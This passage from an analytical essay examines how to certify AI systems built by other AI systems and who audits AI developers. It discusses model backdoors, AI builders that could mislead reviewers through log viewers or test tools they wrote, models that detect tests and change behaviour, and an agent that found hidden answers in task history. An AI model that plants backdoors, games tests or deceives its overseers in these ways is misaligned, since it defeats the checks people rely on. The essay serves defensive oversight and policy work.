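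Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as washing removes germs that nobody can see. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. Suppose it works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and an attacker has corrupted its answer to 37 + 45. The user never asks that question:

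1. The user picks a random number, here 68.
2. The program calculates 37 + 68 = 105, which leaves 05.
3. It calculates 45 − 68 = −23, which becomes 77.
4. It calculates 5 + 77 = 82, the correct answer to 37 + 45.

If the program is wrong for a random 15% of inputs, the chance that at least one of the three steps is wrong is 1 − 0.85<sup>3</sup>, or about 39%. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer soon makes an error very unlikely. The method depends on rewriting one question as several random ones whose answers have a known relationship. Goldwasser and colleagues extended it to tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain kinds of function, such as linear functions or polynomials. Nobody knows a comparable way to rewrite a question about a drug dose or a request for a program.

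Defence in general also has limits. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a game in which the attacker chooses the task but the trigger is random. They proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win exactly when the task is learnable from a reasonable number of examples. If the defender has realistic computing power and certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no defence works for every program of moderate size.

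*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging about backdoors planted only through the labels on training examples, which show the model when to misbehave. The training procedure has to learn the attacker's secret rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot hide the backdoor by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

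Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest thing to get. It doesn't cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or by editing the weights, so the 2022 results still hold. It applies to an AI system that only labels data, but not to one that also writes the training program and picks the random numbers. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by limiting what the AI builder controls, even if nobody can examine the finished model completely.

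### Four candidates

If examining the finished model is not enough, a certifier needs something outside the chain of AI builders to rely on. The three questions for any root apply to each candidate:

| Candidate | What it certifies | Who chooses it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier model that people examined closely | The first builder had no fault that the examiners could find | Usually the developer | Every later model that it helped to build becomes suspect |
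| A small proof checker | A proof is valid | The certifier, from publicly available checkers | Someone corrects the checker and reruns the stored proofs |
| People with tools that the builder did not make | The parts they examined, as far as they understood them | The developer, a customer or a regulator | Faults pass unnoticed, and other people have to repeat the work |
| A second builder of independent origin | Two systems agree on the inputs compared | Whoever orders the comparison | A fault that both builders share looks like agreement |

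### An earlier model that people examined closely

The root could be an early model that the developer freezes and people spend months examining. Only that model or its approved descendants may then build new ones, much as a compiler can be rebuilt from a small, checked seed. An older model has the advantage of a record in real use.

The comparison with the 357-byte seed is weak because nobody can check a model's weights byte by byte. Examiners have to rely mostly on tests, and passing any number of tests does not rule out a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

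A clean ancestor can still have flawed descendants. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the original agents never skipped the certificate check in their tests. The flaw entered later, through the tasks that guided the agents' changes. Examining the ancestor therefore helps only if the developer also controls what each generation learns from.

Risk also accumulates with distance from the root. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has an independent 2% chance of acquiring a flaw that later tests miss and later versions keep. The chance that the tenth generation has at least one such flaw is then 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. Building every new model directly from the examined one would keep each model's risk at 2%, but the developer would give up the help of its newer, more capable models.

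Subliminal learning creates another difficulty, because a model's visible behaviour doesn't fully predict what it will pass on to the models it trains. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar preferences transmitted them to very different degrees, depending on how each teacher had acquired its preference. A model that passed on little to a copy of itself could still pass on more to a different model. Examiners should therefore also test the models that the ancestor trains.

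If someone finds a fault in the ancestor, the developer needs a record of which later models used the ancestor's code, data or judgements. Without that record, the developer has to treat every later model as suspect to be safe.

### A small proof checker

Mathematics offers a root that does not depend on who did the work. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel is the small part that checks them. A proof goes through four steps:

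1. Someone writes the statement in Lean.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. The kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects the proof.

A mistake in the second or third step does no harm, because the kernel rejects the result. The relying party doesn't need to know which AI system wrote the proof, or whether an honest system built that AI system. A valid proof also covers every case, including inputs that nobody has tried, which is a large advantage over a test of behaviour.

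The kernel cannot establish that the statement in the first step is the right one. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and an AI system proves that "balance minus payment is at least 0". In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If the AI system wrote the statement with natural numbers, the statement is true of any software, including software that lets customers overspend, so a valid proof of it doesn't show that the bank's software is correct.

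OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is a larger example. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Where there is a Lean proof, readers can rely on the kernel to check the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the claim in the manuscript. If all 722 had Lean proofs and each comparison took an expert two hours, the work would take 1,444 hours, or about nine months full-time for one person.

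Anyone who relies on such a proof should read the statement and every definition it uses, and have Lean list the proof's assumptions, because the author could have added the desired conclusion as one of them. Programmers have also written separate checkers for Lean proofs. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them is faulty.

If the kernel has a flaw, it might accept a false proof. Recovery is easier than for the other candidates because the proofs are files that anyone can recheck with a corrected kernel. The kernel also depends on the compiler that built it and the processor it runs on, so a certifier should use more than one of each.

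For AI-built AI, a proof checker is suited to verifying the conventional software around a model. A developer could prove, for example, that a sandbox never opens a network connection without approval, even if an AI system wrote the sandbox. A proof checker can't verify that a model gives safe answers to a nurse, because nobody has formally stated what that means.

### People with tools that the builder did not make

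Someone has to decide whether a statement is the right one and whether a test covers what matters, and people can do this without relying on the builder's judgement. They also notice things that no test was designed to detect. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno saw in the record of one agent's work that the model had found the hidden answers in the history of the task files. If they had not noticed this, its scores would have seemed to reflect skill.

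People see an AI system's work only through their tools. Thompson altered the program that displays executables to hide his backdoor, and an AI builder that writes the log viewer, the test program or the summary of results could mislead reviewers in the same way. Reviewers should therefore use tools made before the builder existed or by people who did not use it.

Independent tools are becoming scarce even among researchers who study the problem. Roesner and Kohno had Claude Code write all the code for their test tasks, under one author's direction. Dubiński and colleagues used a Claude model to judge how seriously the chess player had cheated. Neither choice makes the results unreliable, since the researchers published their methods. But a scheme that requires independent tools will have to pay people to maintain them.

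People also can't read everything AI systems write. Suppose AI systems at a company merge 100,000 lines of code a day, and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 31 people. If the company instead reviews a random 5% of changes, and ten changes contain the same fault, the chance of reviewing at least one of those ten is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If only one change contains the fault, the chance is 5%.

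Random sampling is therefore a poor way for human reviewers to find a rare fault. The company could have them read every change to the training rewards, tests and access controls, and leave routine code to automatic analysis. The builder should not decide which changes are routine, because it could then keep a change from the reviewers by classifying it as routine.

This root can fail without any sign, because the record of an approval looks the same whether the reviewer was careful or tired. By occasionally planting known faults, the company could at least measure how many its reviewers catch.

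### A second builder of independent origin

Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to check the first. To check an AI builder, a certifier could have another developer's system build a model to the same requirements, but could not compare the two models the way diverse double-compiling compares compiled programs.

A compiler's source code determines what the compiler does, so compiling that source with two different untampered compilers, then compiling it again with each result, can produce identical files. A request to build a model that answers questions about drug doses leaves almost every detail of the model unspecified, and no second round would make two builders' models match. Even with identical training code and data, two separately trained models do not match bit for bit, because training starts from random weights.

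In the toy model of owl preference, the student started at p = 0 and q = 0 and ended at p = 0.9 and q = 0.3. Suppose another student with the same structure starts at p = 0 and q = 1. It already answers 1, so its answer has to rise by only 2, and it ends at p = 0.6 and q = 1.2. Both students now answer 3, so they would look equivalent to someone who compared only their answers to the number question, but their weights and their preference for owls differ.

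An exact repeat of a training run confirms the record of that run, but it also reproduces any fault in the data or the training code. If a second builder produces another version of the system, the certifier can compare only how the two versions behave.

Matching behaviour is much weaker evidence than matching files. If two models agree on 3,000 random prompts, the certifier can conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than 0.1% of prompts like those. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a billion has about a 0.0003% chance of appearing in the test, but someone who knows it can use it whenever they like.

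Disagreement between models is also less useful than disagreement between compilers, which is rare and traceable to particular bytes. Two honest models disagree often. If they differ on 5% of the 3,000 prompts, a person has to judge 150 pairs of answers, and most will reflect ordinary errors or differences in style.

The result depends on how independent the builders are. Suppose each builder has a 1% chance of introducing a particular fault. If the chances are independent, both models will have it in one case in 10,000. If half of each builder's risk comes from a source they share, such as the same public data or the same poisoned tests, both will have it in about one case in 200. Two companies with separate staff and different base models may still train on the same web pages, including pages written by each other's models. A builder that learned from the other's probabilities is an especially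 poor choice, because preferences passed easily between models in that setting.

A second builder is more useful for work with an exact answer. Suppose two AI systems from different developers each write a program to remove dangerous chemistry from a set of ten million documents, following the same written rules. Each program produces a list of documents to keep. If the lists differ on 400 documents, people can read all 400 and find out which program was wrong. This comparison would miss a rule that both systems misread in the same way, so people should also read some of the documents on which the lists agree.

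## Who vouches for the auditors of AI developers

The people who test AI systems and sign the results usually work for an organisation, such as an auditing firm or a certifier. A hospital that acts on their report relies on that organisation as a browser relies on a CA. The three questions for any root therefore apply to the organisation too.

### The ladder above an ordinary certifier

In most industries somebody also checks the certifier. Suppose an invented company called Hazel certifies smoke alarms:

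1. Hazel tests sample alarms and inspects the factory. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, bars Hazel from designing or selling the alarms it certifies. It also requires that someone who took no part in the evaluation decides whether to issue the certificate.
2. A national accreditation body checks Hazel. Under a second standard, ISO/IEC 17011, its assessors read Hazel's files, interview staff and watch some inspections.
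3. Accreditation bodies from other countries examine the national body in the same way. If they are satisfied, they treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own.

At the top level, accreditation bodies vouch for one another. This alone would be circular, like two keys that sign each other's certificates. In the European Union, the checking ends with governments, because each one appoints a single national accreditation body, which is not allowed to compete for customers.

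The people at each level see only a sample of the work below them. If Hazel carries out 60 inspections a year, six of them carelessly, and an assessor watches two at random, the assessor has about a 19% chance of seeing a careless one. The real chance is probably lower, since inspectors take more care when someone is watching.

In Europe, auditors who assess CAs against the ETSI criteria already need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065. But root programmes can still reject an auditor who has the right credentials. In October 2016 Mozilla announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. The two audits that eMudhra passed are another reason for browser makers to keep this power.

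AI companies can also be certified by auditors who are themselves accredited. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified under this standard by Schellman, an auditing firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The certificate covers the company's procedures and doesn't show how any particular Claude model behaves.

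### Illinois requires audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The audits apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the procedure, which starts in 2028:

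1. The developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses internally, so it should cover a model that builds its successor.
2. Every year the developer chooses and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
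3. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs. The developer may require it to read them on site, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and lists the people involved and their conflicts of interest.
5. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

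The audit largely tests whether a developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself. This is still useful, because a developer that ignores its own rules has to explain why. But an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework.

The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not say who judges it. Illinois has no list of approved auditors and no procedure for disqualifying one. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to arrange a proper audit, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

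### California registers auditors

California addressed this problem with two laws approved in September 2026. The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone, starting in 2029, from selling or carrying out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services and an account of its methods, including the basis for any claim that the methods are accurate. Registration does not involve an examination, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. A registered auditor is therefore more like a company in a trade register than a CA in a root store.

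The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors may not assess their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on the audited system for the developer in the past 12 months. The enacted law bars auditors from taking a job with the audited company during the audit, but an earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months afterwards. The audit report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any gaps in the auditor's access.

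Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor after giving written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the fault or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

The second law is closer to a root programme because it involves selecting certifiers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must act by January 2028 on choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. Under an early draft, if someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators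 dropped this provision, which gave developers less reason to seek certification but also less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

Illinois requires large developers to hire auditors but does not register the auditors. California has a register but no hiring requirement. Congress may eventually combine the two approaches. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system.

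### Pledges by the companies, and the European Commission's power

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) to embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch AI systems build a model, which an auditor who arrives once a year can't do. But the evaluator depends on the developer for access, and the developer can withdraw its pledge.

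On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" check it too, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

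On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027. By early December officials had met the six companies, and the third commitment seems to be becoming more definite, judging by the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

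The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's invitation. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office do this if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can then ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

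### Compared with a browser's root programme

The first row describes how a root programme treats CAs, and the others describe how each arrangement treats auditors or evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who admits them, and by what criteria | Who pays them | Are incidents public? | Who can withdraw recognition, and how fast | Is there a replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser root programme | The browser maker, under published rules and after public discussion | Customers, or donors in the case of free CAs | Yes, in a public tracker | The browser maker, within hours | Yes, often within minutes |
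| Illinois SB 315 | The developer; competence and independence | The developer | No; the state publishes anonymised totals from 2029 | Nobody has an explicit power; the developer can switch auditors | Any competent firm, if one is available |
| California AB 1405 | The state registers them without an entry test | Usually the audited company | The state need not publish misconduct reports | The state, after notice and a chance to respond | Any other registered auditor |
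| California SB 813 | The state; expertise, sound methods and independence | Not fixed by the voluntary framework | The organisations report yearly to the agency and legislature | The state, under procedures still to come | Depends on how many the state selects |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Not fixed by the pledge | No public duty | The developer | The developer would have to admit one |
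| White House accord | The developer; "independent" is the only criterion | Not stated | No; reports go to the board | The developer | Any evaluator the developer accepts |
| European Commission | The Commission; expertise and independence from developers | The Commission | No; developers report serious incidents to the AI Office | The Commission, for its own experts | The Commission can appoint others |

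The largest difference is that AI developers pick the organisation that will judge them, whether in Illinois, under the accord or under the two pledges. By contrast, Mozilla decides whether Firefox accepts a CA, and it can also reject the CA's auditor.

The lack of public incident reports is the next largest gap. Mozilla's tracker let outsiders follow Entrust's failures over six years and see a pattern. In Illinois a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but the state's freedom of information law exempts the report. There is a good reason for confidentiality, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help the next attacker. But it also means nobody outside the state government can tell whether one auditor's clients have more incidents than another's.

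### Who could stop acceptance within hours

If evidence emerged that the auditor of a widely used model had invented its test results, California could begin removing the auditor from its register, and Illinois could consider suing the developer. These steps would change the status of the auditor's report, but the model would continue to answer questions, because no widely used program checks a model's audit before sending it a prompt. Browsers do check websites' certificates, so they stop opening sites that depend on a CA whose recognition has been withdrawn.

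Several organisations can stop a model quickly, but none has a browser maker's position:

- The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. It is also the party under suspicion.
- Cloud companies can stop offering another developer's model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the developers whose models they sell, though, and both OpenAI and Anthropic also sell directly to customers.
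- A customer can block a model on its own systems, which protects only that customer.
- The European Commission can demand a recall, but only after legal steps that take far longer than hours.

Nobody can recall a model whose weights the developer has published, because users have their own copies.

Even an organisation that can withdraw acceptance within hours might hesitate to do so. Browser makers can act quickly against a small CA because its customers can get certificates elsewhere, but they took 19 months to remove the much larger Symantec. A hospital that replaces its dosing model has to test the new one and retrain its staff. Until a tested substitute is ready, stopping the old model may do more harm than the fault in its audit. The power to withdraw acceptance quickly is therefore useful only if customers have prepared a replacement.

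### The case for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that careful developers are at a disadvantage because buyers can't recognise them. It applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers refuse to pay extra for good products because they can't tell them from bad ones.

Suppose half of all dosing models are careful products, which cost $80,000 to supply and are worth $100,000 to a hospital. The rest cost $30,000 and are worth $40,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $70,000, so the careful developer would lose $10,000 on each sale and leaves the market. If a certifier can identify careful products for a fee of $10,000, the careful developer can charge $100,000 and make a profit of $10,000 after paying the fee.

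Certification works only if the certifier is good. For example, a careless developer might make $10,000 by selling an uncertified product to a hospital for $40,000. If it applies for a certificate, it makes $60,000 if it passes and nothing if it fails, so applying is more profitable on average once the chance of passing exceeds one in six. Careless products then start to get certificates, and hospitals have less reason to pay extra for certified ones. The market's need for certification is therefore also a reason to check the certifiers.

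Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that publishing more information doesn't solve the problem, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses exposes them to competitors and opposing lawyers, which puts it at a disadvantage to companies that stay silent. They reviewed ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. They propose tiered certificates. The lowest tier would require evidence that many companies already collect, and higher tiers would require evidence of good results in actual use.

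They also answer the objection that regulation would be more legitimate than voluntary certification. In their view, law sets a minimum but comes slowly, and certification can operate in the meantime. Illinois' timetable supports the point about speed, since the first audits will start about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. They cite SOC 2 as evidence that a voluntary scheme can spread. This security audit became almost compulsory for software suppliers because large customers insisted on it.

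The argument is plausible, but it rests on comparisons with other industries, not on a trial of AI certification. SOC 2 spread because buyers understood what they were asking for. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital investors that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% thought they had the in-house expertise to judge those practices.

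### Audits test what the criteria list

eMudhra's weak keys passed because no audit criterion required a test of key strength. The same could happen with AI, where faults are less familiar and models change faster than standards. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that capable models can increasingly detect a test and change their behaviour, so a good result may show how a model behaves only when it is being tested.

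They propose judging deployed systems by their results and revising the criteria regularly. This would probably have caught Heron, which gave 40 dangerous answers a day. It is much less useful against catastrophic risks, since a model that might help someone make a biological weapon needs to be judged before there are results. For those risks, auditors need freedom to investigate things that the criteria don't mention. California's requirement to list what the auditor did not assess is a modest step, because it at least lets readers see what the criteria did not cover.

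### The audited company pays

Illinois forbids a developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a client and expects to keep that client for four more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, the report costs the auditor an expected 0.3 × 4 × $3 million = $3.6 million, which is more than this year's fee.

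Concern for reputation does not always keep an auditor honest, even when a single client provides little of its revenue. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, and still approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Both companies collapsed. The US Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can bar them from auditing those companies. No AI auditor yet faces routine inspections of this kind.

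A better approach is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with more than 400 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. This is strong evidence that auditors' independence depends on how they are hired, although measuring pollution is far easier than judging an AI model.

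Illinois could copy much of this design. The Act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, so legislators could add auditors' fees to those costs and let the state assign the auditors.

### Auditors depend on the developer's tools

Few organisations have the staff and computers to examine a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). If the developer keeps its materials on site and limits copying, as Illinois allows, the auditor may have to work on the developer's machines and read results through the developer's software, which the audited model may have helped write.

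Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that audits are feasible because developers already produce most of the evidence, such as test results and incident records, and auditors need only standardise and verify it. This answers the worry about cost but makes auditors more dependent on developers, because the auditors then start from records that the developers selected.

Some parts of an audit depend less on the developer's help. An auditor that only checks whether a company followed its own procedures can interview staff and compare records from different departments without examining the model. To test behaviour, the auditor can bring its own questions and use an enclave, as in Google's trial with AVERI. The auditor still needs the developer's help to examine the weights or watch a training run. A regulator could reduce that dependence by paying for a set of tools that any recognised auditor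 may use, and by requiring developers to let auditors install them.
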